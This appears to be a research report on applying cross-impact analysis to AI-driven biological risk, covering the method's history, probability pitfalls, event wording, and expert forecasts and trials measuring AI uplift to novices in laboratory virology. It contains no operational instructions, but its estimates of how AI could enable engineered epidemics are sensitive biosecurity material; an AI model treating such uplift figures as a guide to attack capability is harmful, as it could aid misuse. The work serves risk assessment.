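# Cross-impact analysis of how AI compounds risks from biology, robotics and manufacturing

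## What cross-impact analysis is and what it would have to do here

Cross-impact analysis is a forecasting method that accounts for links between events. An analyst lists events that might happen by some date, then asks experts how likely each one is and how that likelihood would change if one of the others occurred. The answers go into a table, called the cross-impact matrix, with the same events down the side and along the top. A computer uses the table to work out scenarios, which are combinations of events that might happen together, and in some versions also revised probabilities.

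The method looks like a natural fit for the worry that artificial intelligence (AI) may change risks that arise in other fields. Software that can plan a laboratory procedure may matter more once robots can carry it out, and cheap robots may matter more once software can run them. Some links reduce risk, as when AI helps a health agency spot an outbreak sooner. A table of how each development affects the others seems a sensible way to record these links. It is harder to say whether the table can capture what matters about biology, robotics and manufacturing, and the answer depends on how the method uses the numbers.

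### A card game for an aluminium company

Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, recalls that he and Olaf Helmer began developing the method in 1966 by asking whether a forecast could rest on people's ideas about how future events might interact. They first explored the question in a game called Future, which they made for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. The game was not sold in shops, but Kaiser gave away many thousands of copies. The game designer Sid Sackson noted in his diary on 22 October that the general public would not get the game but the mayor of New York would (The Strong National Museum of Play, 1966). The Computer History Museum's entry for *Future, a game of strategy, influence and chance* credits a third designer, Hans Goldschmidt, and lists sixty event cards, a twenty-sided die and play money among the contents.

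Each card described one future event and gave its probability, which Gordon and Helmer had set largely by their own judgement. A roll of the die settled whether the event "happened". If it did, the players turned the card over and read the cross-impacts on the back. These might raise the probability of event 12 by 10 per cent and lower that of event 53 by 15 per cent, with a brief reason for each. The players then rolled for the remaining cards using the revised probabilities. By the end they had one stack of events that had happened and another of events that had not, which together made a scenario.

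Players could also invest in an event they wanted, as a stand-in for spending on research. Gordon remarks that the best investment might be an event one or two steps removed from the goal, because its cross-impacts would carry forward to the goal. Much of the method's appeal for anyone who manages risk is that the same reasoning can be used to look for a step long before a disaster where a modest effort might make the disaster less likely.

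In 1968 Gordon and Hayward put the procedure on a computer, which replaced the dice and let them replay the game many times and count the results. The numbers on the cards still came from somebody's judgement. *The Use of Cross-Impact Matrices for Forecasting and Planning* (Rochberg, Gordon and Helmer, 1970) then presented the matrix as a tool for planners.

### Probabilities or scores

The methods that descend from the game differ in what goes into a cell. In one family, each cell holds a probability or a factor that changes one. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, observe that many of these methods are in effect computerized versions of the card game. In the other family, experts score the strength of each influence, often from −3 to +3, without using probabilities. A prominent example is cross-impact balances (CIB),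 developed at ZIRIUS, a research institute at the University of Stuttgart. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* recommends such methods for subjects where people have only qualitative knowledge of the links and there are too many links to think through unaided.

Roponen and Salo grant that the scoring methods are easy to use and good for exploration, but object that the results cannot feed into a probabilistic risk analysis. In *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021) develop this objection with the example of nuclear waste, where the analyst wants a risk estimate that errs on the high side. A method that picks out a handful of consistent scenarios may leave out the danger in all the rest. They acknowledge that an analyst can add dangerous scenarios by hand, but the scoring methods offer no way to judge whether the additions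 are enough. The objection also applies to engineered pandemics and other rare disasters, where the scenario that matters most may be one that nobody would pick as typical.

### The numbers in a cell

An example with figures from Gordon's illustrations introduces most of the vocabulary. Experts give event A an initial probability of 0.60 and event B an initial probability of 0.50. The analyst then asks how likely B is if A occurs, and the experts answer 0.75. This is a conditional probability, written P(B|A). The joint probability, the chance that both events occur, is 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. If A had no bearing on B, it would be 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, so a forecaster who ignored the link would underestimate the chance of both events by a third.

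The same figures also give the chance of B if A does not occur, provided the 0.50 was meant as B's overall chance. Out of 100 imagined futures, B occurs in 50, and A also occurs in 45 of those. B therefore occurs in 5 of the 40 futures without A, a chance of 0.125.

Analysts often prefer to work in odds, p/(1−p), because multiplied odds always convert back into a valid probability. But tripling a probability of 0.50 gives 1.5, which is above the maximum of 1. B's odds start at 1 and rise to 3 if A occurs, so A has an odds ratio of 3 on B.

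Published multipliers need some care, because different multipliers can describe the same belief. Roponen and Salo divide probabilities instead of odds and would enter 0.75/0.50, or 1.5. An epidemiologist would usually compare B's odds with A against its odds without A, and would get 21. Experiments on AI assistance raise the same problem. They normally compare people who have the AI with people who do not, and the odds without AI are a different baseline from the odds before anyone knows whether A happens.

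A conditional probability also doesn't establish a cause. Seeing fire engines outside a house raises the probability that it is burning, but sending them away wouldn't put out the fire. Roponen and Salo state that their multipliers imply no order in time, so news of a later event can raise the probability of an earlier one. Gordon, however, wanted to trace chains of causes and to test policies by changing an entry and running the matrix again. Testing policies this way requires causal entries. A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know what the release would cause, which an expert can't answer with a correlation alone.

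### Four ways for two technologies to combine

In this report, compounding means that technologies together change a risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Other fields use the word more loosely. The World Economic Forum (2021), writing about climate, describes compound risks as those where two or more drivers affect each other and so make the overall risk more severe, but does not compare that risk to a sum. The stricter meaning is useful because it separates cases that call for different responses.

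The figures below are invented. They give the percentage chance of some harm in a year with neither technology, with each alone, and with both.

| How X and Y combine | Neither | X only | Y only | Both | What the sum of separate effects would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Effects multiply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Both needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Substitutes | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

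Effects add when the harms arise separately. A warehouse that brings in mobile robots and a new solvent will have some collisions and some leaks, and neither makes the other more likely. Probabilities can be added this way only when they are small, since two independent causes at 60 per cent each give a combined chance of 84 per cent, not 120. Effects multiply when the technologies act on successive stages. If one doubles the number of people who attempt something dangerous and another triples the share who succeed, successes go up sixfold. Some harms need both technologies, as a printed part needs the digital file and the printer. When technologies are substitutes, the second adds little to the first. A person who already has a good manual, for example, gains little from a chatbot that can recite it.

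By the definition above, the multiplying case and the both-needed case are compounding and the other two are not. Epidemiologists have long argued over this boundary, often using smoking and asbestos as the example. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that the presence of an interaction can depend on the scale. The second row of the table shows no interaction on a multiplicative scale, since a doubling and a tripling make a factor of six, but it shows an excess of two percentage points on an additive scale. *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* reports the case that Rothman and others have made for the additive scale. It adds that smoking and asbestos together cause more lung cancer than their separate effects would suggest, so reducing either one also reduces the risk attributed to the other. The additive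 scale seems right for decisions about safeguards, because those decisions depend on how much harm a measure prevents.

In the table, removing either technology brings the risk from 6 per cent back to 1 if the harm needs both, but has no effect if the technologies are substitutes. A figure above the sum does not show how the harm comes about. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to reporting medical research, warns that neither scale points to a particular biological mechanism, and describes a layout that shows the separate and joint effects side by side. Telling the four cases apart requires the equivalent of all four columns.

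### Why the method has come up for AI

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) is the main reason to take the question seriously. It reviews ten risk assessment techniques from industries such as aviation, finance and nuclear power. Koessler and Schuett define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that match or exceed people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They encourage companies that aim to build AGI to try cross-impact analysis before their most important decisions, such as whether to release a new model. They suggest that a company start with its own staff and existing software, and they prefer probabilities to scores. One reason they give is that catastrophic risks may be intertwined with other risks, so assessing each one alone can miss something.

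The endorsement is mild, since Koessler and Schuett rank "encouraged" below "recommended" and "strongly recommended". They give the top grade to the Delphi technique, in which experts revise anonymous forecasts over several rounds. They also warn that a cross-impact study can take months and that the usual simulations focus on likely scenarios, possibly at the expense of catastrophic ones. Their worked example is about competition between AI companies (rival releases, funding rounds and new firms) and does not cover biology or factories.

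A year later, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) included cross-impact analysis in a catalogue for people who write safety standards for general-purpose AI, particularly under the European Union's AI Act. Its example splits "advances in AI" into advances in hardware and advances in algorithms. The catalogue is meant only to describe measures and gives no advice on when to use them. Its entry on cross-impact analysis is probably not an independent endorsement, since eight of Koessler and Schuett's ten techniques appear in the same part of the catalogue. Neither work shows that the method suits risks that cross from AI into the physical world.

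Four tests would go some way to settling that.

1. Can the matrix represent the interaction? An ordinary cell links one event to one other, whereas the "both" column above concerns three: two technologies and a harm. Gordon conceded that the important interactions may involve triplets or larger groups, and that including them would enormously complicate the work of collecting judgements.

2. Can its cells be filled from evidence? The best source would be a measurement of uplift, the increase in what people can do with AI help compared with the same people without it. Failing that, the cell holds an expert's opinion. Gordon noted that some uses of the method assume people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than initial ones, and he called the assumption unproved.

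3. Do its numbers cohere, meaning do they obey the rules of probability? With A at 0.60 and B at 0.50, the two must overlap in at least 10 futures out of 100, so an expert who says that B never follows A has contradicted the initial figures. Salo and colleagues point out that experts who work without guidance can produce a set of statements that no probability distribution satisfies, and that it is then hard to say which statement is the wrong one.

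4. Can its output be checked? Coherent numbers may still be badly wrong. The usual check is calibration: of the events to which forecasters give a 20 per cent chance, about a fifth should happen. Koessler and Schuett found theoretical arguments for the accuracy of cross-impact analysis but no empirical studies. A catastrophe that may never occur cannot supply the missing record, so any check has to come from the nearer and more ordinary events in the matrix, the ones that will visibly happen or fail to happen within a few years.

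## Choosing the events and asking for the probabilities

Before asking for any probabilities, the analyst picks a date, lists the events that might matter by then, words each one so that an outsider could say whether it happened, merges events that overlap and records what the list omits. This work determines whether anyone can check the matrix afterwards. Gordon starts with a literature search and interviews with experts, then cuts some events and combines others. He reports that most studies include between 10 and 40 events.

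The analysis cannot account for an influence that is missing from the list. If nobody lists a new vaccine technology, for example, none of the computer's scenarios will contain one. In *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, a master's thesis comparing the main versions of the method, Schindler (1979) notes that analysts often achieve completeness "by fiat". They rate a long list of candidates for importance, keep a manageable number and treat those as the whole problem. They probably have no practical alternative, but a record of the rejected candidates at least lets readers see which dangers the final figures leave out.

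Schindler reports criteria for choosing events from Selwyn Enzer, who had worked on the method with Gordon. An event should bear on a decision, its outcome should be uncertain, and it should be specific enough for someone to establish rigorously whether it occurred. If the list has to be short, the events should also be causally related. Enzer's uncertainty rule excludes developments that almost certainly will not happen, so it needs an exception for catastrophes. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gave a large human-caused epidemic a 0.3 per cent chance in 2028, so applying the rule strictly would remove the event that the study is about.

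### Wording and dates

Schindler also records rules for wording events written by Mitchell and Tydeman, two other developers of the method. An event should describe one development in definite terms. For example, "costs rise by more than 20 per cent in real terms" is better than "costs rise significantly". An event should not take the form "A occurs because of B" unless the cause is part of the study's subject.

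These rules are easy to break. Gordon's own example, a study of the chemical industry, includes the event that increased government intervention in innovation "results from demands for consumer protection and pollution control". If governments intervene more for some other reason, such as national security, two readers could reasonably disagree about whether the event happened. Another of his events is either a declining return on conventional research or a rising investment in it, which are different things. He is also inconsistent about the date, listing his five events with their probabilities of occurring by 2000 and then using the same probabilities in a matrix headed 1985.

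Overlapping categories cause a less obvious problem. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. One category is AI with dangerous capabilities and another is weapons and cyberattacks, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. This overlap is tolerable when experts only rate each risk. In a cross-impact matrix, the expert would have to say how the first changes the chance of the second, and much of the answer would reflect the shared definition instead of any influence. The analyst should merge the two categories or redefine them so they don't overlap.

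### What each extra event costs

With *n* events, each can affect *n* − 1 others, so the experts must answer *n*² − *n* pairwise questions as well as estimate the *n* initial probabilities. Ten events require 90 pairwise judgements, which take three hours at two minutes each. Forty events require 1,560, which take 52 hours at the same rate. Gordon warns that experts are likely to tire before they finish the larger matrix. The 24 categories that Saeri and colleagues used would require 552 judgements from each expert who filled in the whole table.

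Dividing the table among specialists is of limited help. They can answer questions about their own fields, but the cells that matter most for compounding link two fields, such as virology and robotics, and hardly anyone is an expert in both.

The number of questions also rises quickly when an analyst replaces a vague event with several precise ones. The Forecasting Research Institute split AI capability into thirteen scenarios. If those thirteen replaced a single AI event in a matrix of four, the matrix would grow to 16 events and the pairwise questions from 12 to 240. The institute avoided most of these questions by asking how each capability would change the chance of one outcome, an epidemic, and not how the capabilities would affect each other, which in effect filled in one column of a matrix. This is a sensible way to save work, but it omits the chains of influence that a matrix is meant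 to capture.

### Why "advanced AI" cannot be one event

Experts asked what follows "if advanced AI arrives" will picture different things. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three camps in the policy debate: people who think today's systems are overhyped, people who regard AI as a powerful but normal technology like electricity, and people who expect systems that act on their own and may escape control. Averaging their answers would combine estimates about three different events.

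The event "AI helps beginners do biology" is narrower but still too broad, because it had happened for tasks on a computer but not for work in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial for the non-profit Active Site in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory. Half had the internet and AI models, and half had only the internet. The group with AI completed the core tasks no more often (5.2 per cent against 6.6). Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports a similar split among working scientists, who use AI a great deal but get less help from it in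 the laboratory.

A usable threshold therefore specifies the people, the task, the comparison group and the models. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* sets its threshold at a rise of ten percentage points in the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza. It adds a second condition, that AI also helps them plan an attack. These are two events under Mitchell and Tydeman's rule, because a model could meet one condition and fail the other.

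The wording of an event also needs to date the models it refers to. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the transcripts of the Active Site trial and found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made. AI can also pass a threshold while a survey is under way. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but a model did so within months of the survey. Once AI has passed the threshold, the event belongs in the background description, with a probability of 1.

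Capability is also separate from access and safeguards. Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so their result concerns what the models could do, not what the public could get from them. *Converging Risks* treats risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, and a single "advanced AI" row would mix the first two. Separate rows are useful in practice because different people control each factor. A government can require DNA companies to screen their customers without changing any model, and an analyst can test that policy only if screening has its own row. The Forecasting Research Institute took this approach when it asked experts to suppose that AI had reached a given capability and then estimate how safeguards on the models and screening of DNA orders would change the risk.

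### Four events, worded badly and better

A small matrix on AI and biology might start from four events:

- A: AI lets untrained people complete difficult laboratory work.
- R: Robotic laboratories accept remote orders without human review.
- M: Manufacturers sell benchtop DNA synthesisers, desktop machines that make DNA from a typed sequence, without order screening.
- B: A human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 people.

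All four events are still defined too loosely for an outsider to judge whether they happened. The table shows a bad definition of each beside one that would be easier to judge.

| Event | Bad wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| A | AI makes biology easy | By 31 December 2027, a repeat of the Active Site trial finds that at least 25 per cent of novices with AI complete the core tasks, and at least five times the share of those without it |
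| R | Laboratories become autonomous | By 31 December 2027, at least one commercial robotic laboratory completes an outside customer's biological order that no employee has read |
| M | DNA synthesis escapes regulation | On 31 December 2027, at least one manufacturer is selling a benchtop synthesiser that makes a sequence without first checking it against a list of dangerous ones |
| B | AI causes a pandemic | An epidemic that begins in 2028, through an accident or a deliberate release, kills more than 100,000 people within two years |

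The threshold for A comes from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, in which Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a later trial where 25 per cent of the AI group and 5 per cent of the other group succeeded. This wording of A has two weaknesses. Nobody can settle A unless somebody pays for the trial. The word "untrained" is also loose, since about half of the Active Site participants were studying biological subjects, and an expert who pictures a person with no science background would give a lower probability.

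The bad version of R has arguably happened already. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes laboratories where robots and AI run experiments around the clock. The important part of R is the missing human review, which an outsider can't observe directly. The analyst would have to specify what counts as evidence of it, such as the laboratory's published terms or an inspector's report.

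In M, the word "screening" is ambiguous. A list of proposals from the Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, includes checks on the DNA sequences people order, the customers who order them and the buyers of sensitive laboratory equipment. A company might sell its machines only to approved buyers and then let them make any sequence. The better wording counts that as M happening, because it specifies screening of sequences. If such machines are already on sale when the study begins, M isn't uncertain, and the analyst should replace it with an uncertain event, such as sales reaching a certain number.

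"AI causes a pandemic" hides a cell of the matrix inside an event. The study is supposed to find out how far A raises the chance of B, and this wording makes B nearly impossible without A by definition. Parry and colleagues avoid the trap by asking about any human-caused outbreak, accidental or intentional. (Their version also counts an outbreak that does $1 trillion of damage, so its probability isn't quite the probability of B.)

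Somebody must still decide what "human-caused" means when the evidence is disputed. *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a book chapter, reports that in a study of expert opinion on COVID-19, most experts thought a natural origin likely, but roughly 20 per cent gave some other origin a probability above 50 per cent. The source of the 1977 influenza pandemic is still disputed after almost half a century. B therefore needs a named panel, a deadline and a rule for what happens if the panel can't agree.

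The dates in the table are staggered so that A, R and M, if they occur, come before the epidemic, B. If all four events had until the end of 2028, A might occur that December, too late to contribute to an epidemic that had begun in the spring. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise set its capabilities in early 2026 and its epidemic in 2028. Staggering the dates also means that B can no longer cause A, R or M. An epidemic might well push governments to require screening, but the analysis omits that effect, along with freely downloadable models, safeguards on AI systems, better outbreak detection and vaccines.

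### When a shared cause looks like an impact

Cheaper computing could make AI models better and laboratory robots easier to run. An expert who learns that A has occurred might raise their estimate of the probability of R, even if A does not contribute to R.

An invented example shows how this misleads. Suppose computing becomes much cheaper in 50 of 100 futures. A and R each have a 60 per cent chance in those 50 and a 20 per cent chance in the other 50, and neither event affects the other in either group. A and R then each occur in 40 futures, and both occur in 20. The overall chance of R is 40 per cent, but it is 50 per cent in futures with A and 33 per cent in futures without. A government that read those numbers as impacts would expect preventing A to lower the chance of R from 40 to 33 per cent, when it would actually stay at 40.

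Schindler found that the method's developers disagreed about what the number in a cell means. Some treated it as an ordinary conditional probability, which in this example would be the 50 per cent. Others treated it as a causal one, and Murray Turoff treated it as something like a correlation.

The remedy is to give the shared cause its own row, ask for causal effects only, and leave the cell from A to R at "no effect". The row should describe something uncertain, because a shared cause links A and R only if it might or might not happen. If everyone is sure that computing will halve in price, the fall raises A and R in every future, so it belongs in the initial probabilities. Another possible shared cause is a government that is reluctant to regulate biotechnology, which would make both R and M more likely. An expert could easily mistake that for an effect of one on the other.

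### Two ways to ask for an initial probability

Gordon describes two ways to ask an expert how likely an event is before the cross-impact calculation. In the first, the expert assumes that none of the other events has occurred. For B, the question would be "Suppose that A, R and M do not happen. How likely is B?" The calculation then adds the effects of the other events. In the second, the expert considers the whole list, and the question becomes "Allowing for the chance that A, R and M happen, how likely is B?" This answer already includes the cross-impacts, so the calculation mainly tests whether the expert's figures are consistent with each other. Gordon calls the second approach more elegant and says it is often used.

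The two questions sound alike but can have very different answers. In an invented example that leaves out R and M and uses figures far too high for a real epidemic, A has a 40 per cent chance of happening, and B has a 10 per cent chance without A and a 30 per cent chance with it. An expert asked about B in isolation should answer 10 per cent, but one asked to allow for the chance of A should answer 18 per cent (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30).

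Now suppose the expert says 18 per cent and the analyst takes it for an isolated figure. The program leaves B at 18 per cent in futures without A and raises it to 30 in futures with A, which gives 22.8 per cent overall. The expert had already allowed for A, so its influence is counted twice. The estimate is more than a quarter too high, and nothing in the output would reveal the error.

The opposite mistake is easier to catch because it makes the figures contradict each other. If the expert gives 10 percent as the chance of B in isolation and the analyst treats it as the overall chance, B would occur in 10 futures out of 100, yet A and B together would occur in 12. A coherence check would detect this mistake but not the double count.

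Experts may not keep to either question. Schindler thought it reasonable to suppose that people allow for the other events only partly and not very systematically. A panel can also split between the two questions. If half its members answer 10 and half answer 18, the average is 14, which is wrong for both questions. The analyst can reduce the danger by reading out the full question every time and asking each expert afterwards what they assumed about A.

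For A, R, M and B, the second approach is better, mainly because the published forecasts of epidemics take that form. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for an unconditional probability first, then for the probability under particular conditions. The isolated question also gets harder to answer as the list grows. With 40 events, an expert would have to imagine a world in which 39 plausible developments all fail to happen, and few people have any sense of how likely an epidemic would be in that world.

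## Filling the matrix for AI and biology

In the four-event matrix, the cell from A to B records how much AI help for untrained people changes the chance of a human-caused epidemic. Analysts can fill it with existing expert estimates. Since 2025, several groups have asked experts how likely such an epidemic is, and how likely it would be if AI reached a given level of skill. Each pair of answers gives a multiplier for the cell. These multipliers differ by a factor of about three, mostly because the groups made different assumptions about the AI and counted different kinds of epidemic.

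### Expert forecasts from 2025

The largest set of forecasts comes from a Forecasting Research Institute study published in July 2025. The institute recruited 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3 per cent, the baseline mentioned earlier. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent assuming that, by early 2026, AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The superforecasters gave similar answers. This increase multiplies the odds by 5.1 and the probability by 5.0, so the choice between the two multipliers hardly matters for events this rare.

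However, a multiplier calculated from two medians can misrepresent a panel's views. In an invented example, three experts put the baseline at 0.1, 0.3 and 2 per cent and the conditional figure at 0.2, 1.5 and 2.2 per cent. The median rises fivefold, but the experts' own multipliers are 2, 5 and 1.1, with a median of 2. An analyst who can get the individual answers should calculate each expert's multiplier and then take the median.

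OpenAI's o3 model passed this test within months of the survey. It matched a top team in April 2025 in an assessment by the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity research group.

A later survey gives a reason to hesitate before raising the chance of an epidemic to 1.5 per cent, even if the panel's estimates of 0.3 and 1.5 per cent were coherent. From August 2025, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, most of them experts in biosecurity or virology, about a slightly broader class of outbreak. AI had passed the test by then, but the median answer was still 0.3 per cent.

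The two panels had different members, and some of the 77 may not have heard about the test. But most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, so the original supposition, that it would do so by early 2026, probably also led them to imagine AI advancing faster in other ways. The 1.5 per cent would reflect that wider progress as well as the test result, so a multiplier of 5.1 is likely too high as an estimate of what passing the test causes.

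The institute also asked how safeguards would change the risk. The median expert put the chance of an epidemic at 1.25 per cent if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also kept their leading models closed and defended them against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and the law made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. These safeguards removed about nine tenths of the estimated risk that the AI capability had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

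That is a large effect, but it is the combined effect of the two safeguards. An analyst can't use it for the cell from M (the sale of unscreened benchtop synthesisers) to B, because it doesn't isolate the effect of screening. A separate row for safeguards would also need an estimate of the risk with safeguards in place and the capability absent.

### What the Active Site trial measured

The Active Site trial is the closest thing to a direct measurement of uplift in a laboratory. Its 153 novices were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and they worked independently in up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

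The main outcome was completion of three core tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed them, and the difference was not significant (P = 0.759).

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. It is more informative about large effects. A standard calculation from the raw counts puts the true difference in success rates between roughly 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group and 7 in favour of the AI group. In a post hoc analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4,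 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models may have helped novices somewhat or not at all, but they very probably did not produce the fivefold increase in success that event A requires.

The AI group showed signs of a smaller benefit. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In the cell culture task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group finished about six days sooner.

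The trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do to start an epidemic with a chatbot's help. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately, not as one continuous project. The virus they tried to make was relatively safe and, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, is generally simpler to build than influenza. These features make success look easier than it would be for an attacker. But the trial may also have understated how much AI could help. For example, participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to get advice on it.

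The trial also involved only novices. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, notes in a commentary for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, that AI might also help teams of experts, and that trials of this would be much harder to design. Even the novice trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti proposes repeating such trials about twice a year, which gives some idea of the money and work needed to keep a single entry in the matrix up to date.

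That entry is the initial probability of A, since the trial shows that A had not happened by August 2025. The cell from A to B depends on what a different result would imply, and Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters about this. The median forecast for a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 per cent if a repeat with newer models again found about 5 per cent success with AI, 0.7 per cent if it found 25 per cent success with AI and 5 per cent without, and 1.3 per cent if half of the participants succeeded.

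The middle case is almost exactly event A, and the rise from 0.3% to 0.7% gives an odds ratio of 2.3. This ratio compares a world with A to a world without it. The July 2025 ratio of 5.1 instead compares a world where AI passes the test to the experts' overall forecast, which already allowed for some chance that AI would pass.

The forecasters did not expect A soon. After they saw the trial's result, their median forecast for the AI group in a repeat was 7 per cent in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. They disagreed far more about the level of risk. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold spread. The trial's result changed their estimates only a little. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

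### Building the risk from its parts

In an earlier report for GovAI, Righetti did not ask for the conditional probability directly but calculated it from smaller estimates. The model covers one danger, an epidemic that a lone attacker or a very small group causes with an engineered virus. It sorts people into those with doctorates in laboratory biology, science and engineering graduates, and others. For each group Righetti estimates four quantities:

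- how many people there are
- what share could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share of those the authorities or other obstacles would stop
- what share would try in a given year

Together these give an expected number of attacks per year. Righetti multiplies that by the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, about 20 per cent, to get the yearly probability of an epidemic. Multiplying that probability by a sixth estimate, the number of deaths if an epidemic occurs, gives the expected deaths per year.

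The baseline probability is 0.15 per cent a year. Righetti then supposes that AI has crossed the two thresholds in GovAI's definition, one for laboratory coaching and one for help with attack plans, and that nobody has added safeguards. Under these assumptions, the share of graduates who could make a virus rises from about 1 to 11 per cent, and the share of people with laboratory doctorates who could do so rises from 20 to 40 per cent. The yearly probability rises to 1.0 per cent.

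The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the risk rises only about sevenfold. Most of the added people lack a doctorate in laboratory biology, and Righetti assumes that such people are less likely than specialists to attempt an attack. But Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the share of graduates and others who would try, which a laboratory trial can't test. If AI left that share unchanged, the risk in the AI case would be between two fifths and a half lower, based on the model's rounded inputs.

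Righetti's 90 per cent ranges are wide, at 0.02 to 1.4 per cent for the baseline and 0.15 to 13 per cent with AI. Their large overlap does not by itself make the increase doubtful, because the two calculations share much of their uncertainty. Both use the same chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, so it cancels when one result is divided by the other. The multiplier, an odds ratio of 6.7, is therefore less uncertain than either probability. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1 per cent for the baseline and 0.6 per cent with AI, an odds ratio of 6.0.

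Neither number can go straight into the cell, because B also includes laboratory accidents and attacks by states, which the model leaves out. If the overall chance of B is 0.3 per cent and AI adds 0.85 percentage points through lone attackers, the total is 1.15 per cent and the odds ratio for B is only 3.9. This figure is rough because it combines a baseline from one source with an increase from another.

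The trial suggests that mid-2025 models had not crossed the laboratory threshold of ten percentage points, since the upper end of its interval is about seven points for a virus easier to make than influenza. But agreement among these sources should count for less than agreement among independent ones, because Righetti helped lead the trial and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey in which reviewers assessed the model.

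### What later evidence adds

All of these estimates predate the models of late 2026. The most direct evidence about newer models comes from the reanalysis that Rodriguez and colleagues published in November 2026. They examined one of the core tasks, in which only 12 of the 77 people with AI succeeded. According to the notebooks, only 29 people had started the hands-on work with a plan that could succeed. The rest had either not reached the hands-on work or had gone wrong in a step they could do on a computer, where the models often gave bad advice. The low success rate had previously looked like a failure of practical skill.

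Among those 29 the success rate was 41 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the whole group. A better model would not necessarily bring everyone up to 41 per cent, since the people who found a workable plan may also have been more able. Still, bad advice explains part of the trial's low uplift. The 2026 models avoid several of those mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions, so Rodriguez and colleagues think future trials could find more uplift. The forecasts of 7 per cent for 2026 and 11 per cent for 2030 came before this reanalysis and may be too low.

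In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more broadly against relying on inexperience as a protection, saying that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They base this on their team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, so it is informed opinion rather than a measurement of uplift.

Benchmarks are easier to update than trials, but their results are harder to turn into an entry in the matrix. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which an AI agent interprets raw experimental data. These tasks are closer to ordinary laboratory work than exam questions are, but the agent does them itself, so the scores do not measure how much better a person would do with its help. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026)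 introduces a review that is mainly about the gap between such scores and an estimate of real-world risk. The virology test is a good example of the problem, since AI passed it and the next panel's median forecast did not change.

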